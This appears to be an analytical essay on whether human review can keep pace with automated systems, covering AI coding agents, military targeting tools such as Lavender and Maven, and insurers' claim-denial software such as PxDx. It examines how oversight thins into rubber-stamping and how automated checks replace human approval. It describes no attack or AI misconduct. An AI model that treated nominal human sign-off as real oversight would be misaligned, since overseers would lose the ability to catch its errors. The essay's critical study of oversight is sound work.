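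Routine human approval was a poor safeguard for this kind of decision, and an automated safeguard did much better. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who works roughly this way. He runs three or four sessions at once without approving each step, but goes back to checking every item when the work affects other teams.

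Removing one review step can add work at the next. Among business customers, people who use the automated check submit about 25 percent more pull requests, which are sets of finished changes that usually need a colleague's approval. The transport company Nuro runs agents overnight, and by morning they have pull requests ready for its engineers to review. The engineers no longer have to approve each command, but they have more finished code to read.

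### More code than anyone can read

Anthropic's engineers are an extreme case. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. In the three months to the end of September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its stock market listing, contains figures on how much code its engineers produce and states that they increasingly "direct and review" Claude's work and write less code line by line.

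Suppose that in 2024 a colleague needed 20 minutes to review what one engineer wrote in a day. At the same depth, 45 times as much code would take 15 hours to review. Even an engineer who no longer wrote code and spent all six of her productive hours on review could cover only 18 times the 2024 volume.

The calculation may overstate the problem. The filing does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, or give the share of code used without human edits. Long stretches of repetitive code can also be quick to check. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a much lower multiple for the second quarter of 2026, when engineers shipped eight times as much code per day as in 2024. An eightfold increase would fit into the imaginary engineer's day. The two figures may count different things, so the gap between them is not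 a reliable measure of growth over the summer. Claude also helps review the code, which saves the engineers some work but means a machine is checking a machine's output.

Romanchuk and Bondar compare G, the rate at which agents generate decisions that need approval, with H, the rate at which a person can properly verify them. This comparison restates Naito's constraint, with G as V and H as C divided by L. A company can raise G by running more agents in parallel, but H grows at best in proportion to the number of reviewers. If every change still needs an individual's approval and managers favour speed, a responsibility vacuum follows.

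The argument covers only decisions that are irreversible or damaging to get wrong, such as releasing software to customers or making a payment. A company can easily undo many code changes, and a thin review may be good enough for those. A company also decides how many agents it runs, so unlike a patent office it can slow the flow, though it then loses some of the speed it wanted from the agents. Open-source projects have less control because they accept code from strangers. On GitHub, where many of them keep their code, the share of projects with activity from coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic.

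### Can better tools shorten the review?

If a tool cut the required review time from ten minutes to two, the reviewer could handle 180 cases a day instead of 36. But it is hard to tell whether the tool has reduced the work that a proper review needs or only the work that the reviewer does.

The clearest way to save reviewers' time is to use programs for the questions they can settle. Reid and colleagues note that software is unusual because programs can check much of an agent's output and errors show up quickly. In law, by contrast, a qualified practitioner has to assess the result. Many jobs contain both kinds of question. In the knee surgery request, a program can confirm that the procedure code is on the list, so the clinician doesn't need to check it again. But someone still has to read the notes to judge whether the patient's earlier treatment failed.

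Even good automated checks can weaken human review. Most software teams use a system that builds and tests each proposed change and reports whether it passed. A change that passes runs and satisfies the existing tests, but those tests may be insufficient, and the change may not do what its author was asked to do. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that as teams add more tests, reviewers with a fixed amount of time look at the results and spend less time on the code. Eventually the team comes to expect this, and fewer people stay in the habit of reading code.

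Their argument, again made without measurements, is about whether anyone understands the decision, not how many mistakes get through. The formula for undetected errors shows that understanding can fall without more mistakes getting through. If 5 percent of 1,000 changes are faulty and a reviewer catches 80 percent of the faults, ten get through. If new tests remove half the faults beforehand and the reviewer relaxes until she catches only 60 percent of the rest, ten still get through. If she relaxes less than that, fewer faults get through even though she understands less of the code.

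Naito is sceptical about tools for a different reason. He divides review time into triage, judgment and response, such as writing a reasoned rejection. By triage he means working out whether a passage is a fact, an inference or an opinion, and so what standard applies to it. He argues that more accurate software shortens only the time for judgment, largely because people skip the checking. He seems too pessimistic about the response. A program can draft the detailed refusal letter that Medicare requires, and a clinician who has just read the file can check a draft faster than she could write one. Triage may also be quick when every case has the same form. An insurance reviewer knows before opening the file that the question is whether the case meets the coverage criteria.

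A tool that opens the file at the relevant scan saves the clinician a search and still lets her judge the scan herself. A tool that shows a two-line summary instead saves more time, but she can no longer tell whether the summary is wrong. The institution's records would show faster review in both cases. To tell whether a tool made reviewers miss more errors, the institution would have to seed the queue with errors before and after introducing it and compare how many the reviewers catch.

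The contrast between plans and commands in Claude Code suggests a different improvement, asking people fewer and better questions. A plan may take longer to read than a command, but it can replace dozens of approval requests and gives the user something to disagree with. The user still has to trust the agent to follow the plan, or rely on another check to stop it if it doesn't.

If the review load keeps growing, a single improvement in tools helps only for a limited time, as does a single round of hiring. At 30 percent growth a year, a tool that halves the required review time with no loss of depth offsets 2.6 years of growth, the same as doubling the staff.

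## Review times reported in military targeting

Armies can set their own software to propose fewer targets, but judging by the public figures, they mostly seem to want more targets from the same number of people or fewer. These figures include very little about review time. Most count targets or strikes, and the two direct estimates of review time come from an Israeli and an American officer who each told a journalist how fast he worked.

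### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The Israeli estimate comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation that +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. It drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and had worked with AI that generated targets. They told Abraham that Lavender, a program the Israeli military used there, marked suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, however junior, as potential targets. The program had marked as many as 37,000 people, along with their homes.

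One source said that he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person marked by the Lavender program was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024). He said staff were often only a "rubber stamp" for the machine. *‘Lavender’* reports that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the program's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why it had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence behind the choice.

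Checking that a target is male will catch the error if Lavender has marked a woman by mistake, but not if it has marked a man with no connection to either group. The sources believed that Lavender was wrong about roughly one person in ten, according to podcast notes on Global Player. On a list of 37,000, that would be about 3,700 people. An error could also kill people other than the one marked. Democracy Now!, which interviewed Abraham, reported that a program called "Where's Daddy?" tracked people on the list so that the military could strike them at home with their families.

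A shortage of staff does not obviously explain the 20-second reviews. At that pace, reviewing 37,000 people once each takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,170 hours, which 28 officers with six productive hours a day could finish in 37 days. Ten minutes may be far too little time to decide whether to kill someone, but a national army could find several times that many officers. But the names may have arrived in bursts while commanders waited for targets. In a 2021 book published under a pen name, the man whom Abraham identifies as the commander of the intelligence unit 8200 complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. He wanted technology to remove this limit, which corresponds to review capacity in Naito's formula.

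The 20-second figure is one person's estimate of his own working habits, so it isn't evidence of what was usual across the army. Officers were reportedly not required to check, which is more serious because it would have allowed all of them to work that way.

### The Israeli military's answer

The Israeli military (IDF) published a statement about these tools in June 2024 and last updated it on October 19, 2026. In it, the IDF (2024) denies that the tools select targets autonomously or that it uses them in ways that violate international law. It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. A related tool, Habsora ("the gospel"), suggests physical objects that may have a military use. The IDF states that neither can be the sole basis for identifying a target.

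Under the IDF's rules, a trained analyst has to identify each target, and an authorised intelligence officer has to approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from that strike. An analyst who receives a suggestion from Habsora must independently examine the reasons for it.

Much of this is compatible with what the officers told Abraham. The IDF denies that a machine chooses targets without a person, and in Abraham's account a person did approve them. The IDF gives no review times, so it has not contradicted the 20-second figure. Three people may each have had to decide, with one of them spending 20 seconds on his part, and a commander may have spent much longer assessing the expected harm to civilians. An officer who confirmed that the target was male could even have formally met the rule against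 relying on Lavender alone, since he added a check to the program's output.

The two accounts cannot both be right about what the army required in the first weeks of the war. Either officers had permission to adopt Lavender's lists without a thorough check, or the procedures the IDF describes applied to every target. The IDF also denies that Lavender is a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. A change in the rules could explain part of the conflict, because Abraham describes the start of the war and the IDF describes regulations now "in force", but the IDF does not offer that explanation. Logs of when each officer opened and approved a file could show how long the reviews took, but the IDF's statement contains no such data.

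### Eighty targets an hour

The American estimate concerns the Maven Smart System, which US forces use to find and strike targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to have AI search drone video that analysts had no time to watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains how the system works. Image-recognition models label possible targets in live drone or satellite video, and a yellow box appears around each one. The user selects a box and compares the aircraft or other weapons that could reach the target by time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same interface, which the data company Palantir built.

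An officer told the journalist Katrina Manson that he could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. He was describing a pace he could reach, and he may usually have worked more slowly.

The 75 seconds that Maven saved him may have been time spent searching for information or time spent thinking about it. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that people used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and only 3 percent analysing it. If that is right, software that puts everything on one screen can make targeting much faster without reducing the time spent on judgment. CSIS takes this view, concluding that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It gives no error rates or review times to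 support this, and it relies partly on unpublished documents from Palantir.

CSIS also quotes staffing figures that are harder to reconcile with that conclusion. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell from Operation Iraqi Freedom, the invasion of Iraq that began in 2003, which had more than 2,000 people. If matching its performance means handling as many targets, each target received about a hundredth of the human time.

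Cukor's estimate accounts for most of that drop. Three percent of the work of 2,000 people would take 60 people, but the new cell had 20. So even if Maven did all the gathering, the time people spent analysing each target would have fallen by about two-thirds. His estimate was rough, and he was not describing that particular cell. The software also does some of the analysis now, such as counting vehicles. People spent less time on each target, but CSIS does not report how many mistakes either cell made, so the comparison does not show whether their judgments got worse.

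The US Army has wanted to go faster still. In May 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directed the agency that runs part of Maven, described a vision of a unit making 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour. He included both "choosing and dismissing targets" in that number (Breaking Defense, 2025). For a team of 20, this leaves 72 person-seconds per decision. If only five of them make decisions while the others support them, each decision gets 18 seconds of a decider's time.

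A unit could spend less time on dismissals, since dismissing a target does not kill anyone, although it may leave a threat to the unit's own soldiers in place. If 900 of the 1,000 decisions were dismissals and took 30 person-seconds each, the other 100 could have seven and a half person-minutes each. This would work only if bad targets were easy to recognise, but the errors that matter most involve bad targets that look like good ones.

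### A thousand targets in a day

On February 28, 2026, the United States began Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran. According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the system. In a May statement to Congress, the Pentagon's chief AI officer credited Maven and a related data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). That averages about 340 targets a day over the 38-day campaign.

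A thousand strikes in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. The time available to review each target also depends on how many teams share the work, so reviewers did not necessarily spend 86 seconds on each one.

| Teams working around the clock | Time per target at 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours |

The strike counts do not include the number of teams or the targets that officers spent time examining but rejected. Much of the review for the first day must also have happened earlier, because planners can approve a fixed site such as an airfield long before a war starts. The first day's count, though the largest, is therefore probably the least useful for estimating how long officers spent on each target.

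Stanley's figures for speed have a similar problem. He told Congress that the tools had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and later in the same statement he said that the time to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. He was presumably describing different stages. Either timeline could shrink because messages travel faster, even if officers spend as long as before examining the evidence.

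Hvylya, a news site that draws on Manson's reporting, cites intelligence officials who put the pace at 5,000 targets a day after the military added large language models to Maven. The Iran campaign averaged less than a tenth of that, so the figure is better read as the system's capacity than as a count of actual decisions.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the region, has said that humans always make the final decision on what to strike. Even if that held for all 13,000 targets, it would not show how closely anyone examined them, because a person can make a final decision after 20 seconds, as the Israeli officer did.

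On September 16, 2026, witnesses warned members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI plays a growing role in recommending targets and leaves people less time to intervene, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). This was apparently the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Its witnesses included staff of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and the commission added Abraham's article on Lavender to the record.

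The Pentagon's leaders treat speed as an advantage that the United States cannot give up. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named "targeting cycles" among the uses of AI in which the country has to stay ahead. There is a good case for speed with targets such as mobile missile launchers, which may fire or drive away within minutes. A late strike may also hit whoever has since arrived at the spot. The case is much weaker for buildings, because they stay in place while someone checks what is inside.

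### The school in Minab

During the Iran campaign, a deadly strike hit a school in the city of Minab. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in the inquiry into the strike. According to those officials, staff took days to match sites from the military's library of possible targets, compared with weeks or months in previous conflicts, and had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets.

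This is evidence that the military hurried its review of the list as a whole. It does not show how long anyone spent on the site in Minab, or whether a longer review would have revealed the school. "A matter of days" could still allow a fair amount of time per site, depending on the number of reviewers. Twenty people working twelve hours a day for five days would have 72 minutes for each of 1,000 sites, while five people would have 18 minutes. Bloomberg's account, as Drone Wars UK quotes it, does not give the number of reviewers.

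Haste and AI are also separate explanations. An old entry in the library could have described the building wrongly without any AI being involved, and the reassessment would then have been the last good chance to correct it. A hurried officer could also have missed a misidentification made by software. Drone Wars UK, which campaigns on military drones, thinks AI's supporters inside the Pentagon probably wanted to show how fast the military could generate large numbers of targets, but it gives no direct evidence of such pressure in this case. Palantir has repeatedly said that its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

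No official finding on whether AI or hurried review contributed to the strike appears to be public. The available evidence gives reason to suspect hurried review, mainly because the officials themselves described how much faster the work had gone. The evidence about AI is weaker, because Maven's use during the campaign does not show that it was involved with this target.

### Somalia before and after Maven

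If faster targeting led to worse decisions, more civilians might die in each strike. Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm, looked for such a change in Somalia, where it has tracked alleged US strikes since 2007. Its analysis, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published with The Intercept on November 18, 2026, compares the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. According to Manson, Maven's image recognition arrived that month at the Somali airbase where US special forces were stationed. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts. The last row of the table gives deaths per strike.

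| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Minimum civilian deaths more than tripled. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about two-thirds of the increase came from the larger number of strikes and the rest from more deaths per strike.

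The higher toll is weak evidence about AI. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, chance alone could easily produce that difference in the share of strikes that harmed civilians. The rules had also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the requirement to be nearly certain that the target was present and that civilians would be unharmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

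Letting more officers approve strikes itself changes human review, because it increases review capacity without new software but makes the approvers less senior. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate this change from the effect of Maven, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi accepts that this makes it almost impossible to draw significant conclusions about AI's role in civilian harm. The analysis gives some reason to doubt the claim that AI made strikes safer, since Airwars found no sign of this in Somalia. It also has no data on how long anyone spent reviewing a target.

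One case from Syria shows where review time would matter. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed two men on their way home from work at an olive press and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

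According to Shabibi, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. Somebody still had to work out who was in it and whether they posed a threat, and Shabibi does not report how long the commander had to do that. The software may have made the decision more urgent by detecting the vehicle near a raid already under way. But waiting was also risky, because the soldiers on the ground could have been in danger if the vehicle had carried fighters.

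Manson reports that Maven's first models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had first trained the models on drone footage from there. Where accuracy was that low, an operator who accepted detections quickly would have let through many errors.

Outsiders usually depend on the military to tell them whether AI was involved in a strike. Airwars and The Independent asked about a strike on February 2, 2024 that killed a civilian, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A US military spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process".

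### Britain's "human by exception"

The British armed forces are building the Digital Targeting Web. POST, the UK Parliament's research office, describes it as a series of connected systems intended to let the forces make and carry out targeting decisions faster. The first parts are due in 2026. POST compares it with Ukraine's DELTA, which, according to the Ukrainian government, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls the idea strong and argues that its success depends on aligning organisations, technology and trust.

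British defence documents that came to light in November 2026 use the phrase "human by exception". The phrase suggests management by exception, in which people see only the unusual cases. How much human control this would remove depends on the stage of targeting. A person would still decide whether to strike if software only sorted images this way, but not if it approved strikes.

Such an arrangement would also change what a review time means. If software settles 950 of the 1,000 decisions that the team of 20 faces in an hour, the team has 24 person-minutes for each of the other 50, compared with 72 person-seconds before. Its average review time is twenty times longer, although no person has looked at 95 percent of the targets. This might still be better than having people review every target if the software reliably picks out the doubtful cases, since a reviewer may not find much in 72 seconds.

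The Ministry of Defence has a policy on human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Drone Wars UK calls the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness", according to Computer Weekly, and considers it impossible to know how the policy will work in practice. International law may not make this clearer. In November 2026, governments were deciding whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the definition in those talks covers only systems that both select and strike targets. Bot Mutiny notes that this would exclude target identification systems such as Maven. The definition would seem to include a system that struck ordinary targets without human approval, even if it referred unusual ones to a person.

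The ministry would need to know how often the software had wrongly treated a target as ordinary. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, a critical article for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, raises the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry would be unlikely to discover which strikes a person should have reviewed first.

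## Review times reported in health insurance claims

In early 2022, doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied through a system called PxDx, according to company documents. That is much less than the Israeli officer's 20 seconds per target. PxDx only compared the codes on a claim with a list, so it did not need advanced AI.

### How PxDx worked

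*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a March 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system. More than a decade earlier, a Cigna team led by Alan Muney had listed tests and procedures and the illnesses for which Cigna would accept each one.

Claims arrived after the patient had had the test. The software checked whether the diagnosis on the claim was among those listed for that test. If it was, Cigna could pay automatically; otherwise, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said the medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

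Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, the reviews took about 100 hours. At ten minutes each, they would have taken 50,000 hours, the work of about 200 doctors spending six productive hours a day on them for two months. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month. She and two colleagues handled most of the two-month total, about 264,000 claims. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

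The denials saved money only if these doctors spent almost no time on them, so their speed was not simply the result of a growing backlog. An ordinary medical denial went through a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the tests cost about as much, so Cigna used to pay claims for them without review. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. Its officials estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Cigna added the test, although a proper review of each claim would have cost more than that.

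Cigna thus chose how many recommendations its doctors received, as an army does when it configures its own targeting software. Muney told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection manually would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors. Cigna could have kept paying the claims without hiring any more doctors.

Whether a second or two is enough depends on what the doctor has to decide. A doctor can confirm that a diagnosis is missing from a list in about that time, but the software has already checked this. Deciding that a test was not medically necessary for a particular patient requires some knowledge of the patient. Medicare also blocks wrongly coded claims automatically, as does Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, but neither uses that system to reject payment on medical grounds.

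Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test in 2021 because of persistent bone pain. It confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified. The second Cigna doctor had apparently consulted the records too, so reading them was not enough to correct this mistake.

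### Cigna's answer

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it automatically approved claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. Cigna also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it repeatedly declined to give further details.

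Cigna gave a fuller account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), in which each side of a lawsuit over PxDx summarised its case. Cigna says that medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", and approve the denial if they agree that the service was unnecessary. It says they can work efficiently because its coverage policies already draw on the latest peer-reviewed research.

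Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and would not support the plaintiffs' claims anyway. It adds that its letters give the specific reason for each denial and explain how to appeal, and that its doctors overturn denials when an appeal shows that the service was necessary. Most of its contracts with in-network doctors also protect patients from having to pay the unpaid bill. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

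Cigna gives no review time of its own in these replies. Its list of what the doctors consult does not mention the patient's medical records, so it does not address the former employees' main complaint. Reading a procedure, a diagnosis code and a coverage policy would take longer than the 1.2-second average, so either the average is wrong or the doctors did not read all of this for every claim, perhaps because they knew the policies for common tests by heart. Muney's statement to ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews the PxDx cases is harder for Cigna to explain.

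Cigna also notes that ProPublica described PxDx as a cheap way to find claims that the company "had a right to deny", though in the article that description appears to be Muney's opinion. The point is still fair, because if the diagnosis on the claim doesn't justify the test, the patient loses nothing the plan owed them, however quickly the doctor signed. A rushed review harms the patient when the list is wrong or the codes leave out the reason for the test.

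### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other Cigna members sued the company in California in July 2023. Kisting-Leung's doctor had referred her for an ultrasound because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer. Cigna denied the claim, leaving her with a $198 bill. The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) cites Cigna's own policy, under which the scan is medically necessary for women at increased risk of ovarian cancer.

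In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for the benefits themselves. According to Cigna's summary, they could not point to anything in their plans that required Cigna to cover the services or prohibited it from using a system like PxDx. Drozd also removed three of the six plaintiffs, including Kisting-Leung, for lack of standing, although the case still has her name.

Two claims survived for at least some plaintiffs. One accuses Cigna of breaching its duty to act in members' interests under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on employers' benefit plans. The other relies on California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News reported that the judge let them proceed because Cigna itself requires a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. That requirement helped the plaintiffs more than the wording on which services Cigna covers.

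Another plaintiff left the case on August 12, 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch as the remaining plaintiffs. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed giving the plaintiffs until October 29 to ask for permission to represent other affected members, and Cigna until January 11, 2027 to respond. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. The March 2025 ruling tested only whether the allegations could support a claim, so it did not settle how long the doctors spent on reviews or should have spent. A similar lawsuit, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is under way in Connecticut.

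### nH Predict and the pressure to agree

UnitedHealth, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with records of earlier ones. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted length (less than five hours for a 20-day stay), and that employees who strayed from the target risked discipline or dismissal.

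UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need, and says that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. In *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the patients' claims in February 2025 because Medicare law displaced them. He let the patients pursue claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith because, according to the plan documents, clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

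If STAT's account is right, the employees could have had plenty of time for each patient and still followed the prediction. Hiring more reviewers would not have solved that problem, although it could in principle have solved Cigna's. Logs showing when a doctor opened and signed each claim would help settle the dispute about PxDx, while the dispute about nH Predict depends more on evidence of what managers told employees and what happened to those who disagreed.

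### Why overturned denials do not give the error rate

The *Lokken* plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has an error rate of 90 percent, because more than nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. Becker's Payer Issues' *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* reports that members of Congress have cited a 2018 federal watchdog report on Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare. The watchdog found that 75 percent of appealed denials were overturned.

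The success rate of appeals describes only the denials that somebody appealed. The Hertel Report's *Prior authorization troubles persist as WISeR model faces scrutiny* mentions data in which patients appealed 7 percent of denied claims and won two-thirds of the appeals. Out of 1,000 denials, 70 would be appealed, and about 47 of those appeals would succeed. Nobody reviews the other 930 denials again. Assuming the appeals were decided correctly, the two-thirds figure is compatible with an error rate anywhere from 4.7 percent, if all 930 were correct, to 97.7 percent, if all 930 were wrong.

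People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't, so the error rate among appeals would overstate the rate for all denials. But many patients pay small bills they don't owe because an appeal is too much trouble. A successful appeal may include new evidence, in which case the first reviewer could have been right on the information available. And a failed appeal doesn't prove that the denial was right, as van Terheyden's first attempt shows. A better estimate would require independent doctors to re-examine a random sample of all denials, appealed or not.

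Cigna estimated that 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would never have received a second review. The complaint against Cigna uses a much lower figure, 0.2 percent, but that figure comes from an analysis of plans sold on the public insurance marketplaces, not of PxDx.

### What the law requires of the reviewer

Many states already required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejected it on medical grounds. California's insurance regulations require a "thorough, fair and objective" investigation. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who rubber-stamped the output of matching software would have trouble complying with state law, under which they are expected to be objective and flexible in each case.

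*Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, describes both the newer rules and the general ones. The main requirements for a denial on medical grounds depend on who provides the coverage.

| Coverage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | A health care professional must review the denial, and software may not decide without considering individual circumstances |
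| Medicaid managed care | "An individual" with appropriate expertise must make the decision |
| Employer plans under ERISA | The plan must give claims a "full and fair" review |
| State-regulated insurance | Rules vary, but some states let only a licensed health professional issue the denial |

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers AI, algorithms and other software tools, so an insurer could not easily avoid it by arguing that its system is not an algorithm. A tool used to judge medical necessity must take account of the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, and only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny care as not medically necessary. Software that uses little more than a procedure code and a diagnosis code would seem to fall short of the first requirement, even if a doctor signed every denial.

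Other states have laws with some of the same elements. Illinois requires a "clinical peer" to make the decision and does not let an automated process decide alone. Alabama requires AI used for prior authorisation to consider the patient's clinical history. Utah makes insurers disclose that they use AI, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an automated system at any time.

The main themes that KFF identifies in state laws passed by late April 2026 do not include minimum review times, limits on reviewers' workloads or duties to report how long reviews take. KFF's account of the federal rules does not mention such requirements either. A survey of themes could miss an unusual clause in a single state, but these requirements are evidently not common. California's SB 1120 also concentrates on who decides and what the software considers. The periodic checks that California requires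 concern the tool's accuracy and could fail to detect a doctor who rushes reviews.

A rule that software must not be the only decision-maker probably would not have stopped PxDx alone, because a doctor signed each denial. EU regulators addressed this problem in their Article 22 guidance by not counting token human involvement. American regulators could reach a similar result by interpreting words such as "thorough" or "full and fair", but KFF notes that nobody has yet interpreted "full and fair" for AI in guidance or updated regulations.

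The state laws also don't cover many insured people, because most workers with insurance through their jobs are in plans that the employer funds itself, and ERISA generally exempts those plans from state insurance law. The federal Department of Labor can intervene. It accused one large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk without an individual medical evaluation, and the company settled by setting up a fund for the affected patients. The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws that it considers cumbersome but keep general consumer protections. It is unclear whether the insurance laws would be overridden.

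### The first months of WISeR

WISeR, Medicare's six-state trial of prior authorisation, requires a clinician to review every refusal and sets a deadline for answering requests. Its early records contain much more about the deadline than about the review. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for documents, found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. Hanson reports that by late February CMS had learned that the Arizona contractor, Zyter, had sent no decision letters. Zyter said the problems were technical and had not affected the clinical review.

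In Washington State, 16 hospitals told their association that procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes an Oklahoma rancher, Bill Curry, who spent 10 hours on the road for a spinal injection because his clinic did not have approval the first time. Doctors who asked to discuss a refusal with a clinician reported waiting up to 90 minutes on the phone, according to a June letter to CMS from Rep. DelBene's office (2026).

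Overload did not always lead to denials. About a month before the launch, the Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. This was much safer for patients than PxDx's batches of denials, although Medicare may have paid for some unnecessary treatment. Innovaccer had a reason to avoid automatic approvals, since WISeR pays contractors for prevented spending. EFF also found that poor quality scores reduce a contractor's pay by only 5 to 10 percent.

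In the first three months, two contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests, and one of them, Virtix in Washington State, refused more than it approved. Those counts do not show how carefully the clinicians read the files. Figures from Texas are more informative. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that the contractor there, Cohere Health, approved about 62 percent of requests on first submission and 84 percent after review by physicians. So about 58 percent of the requests not approved at first (22 of every 38) were approved later.

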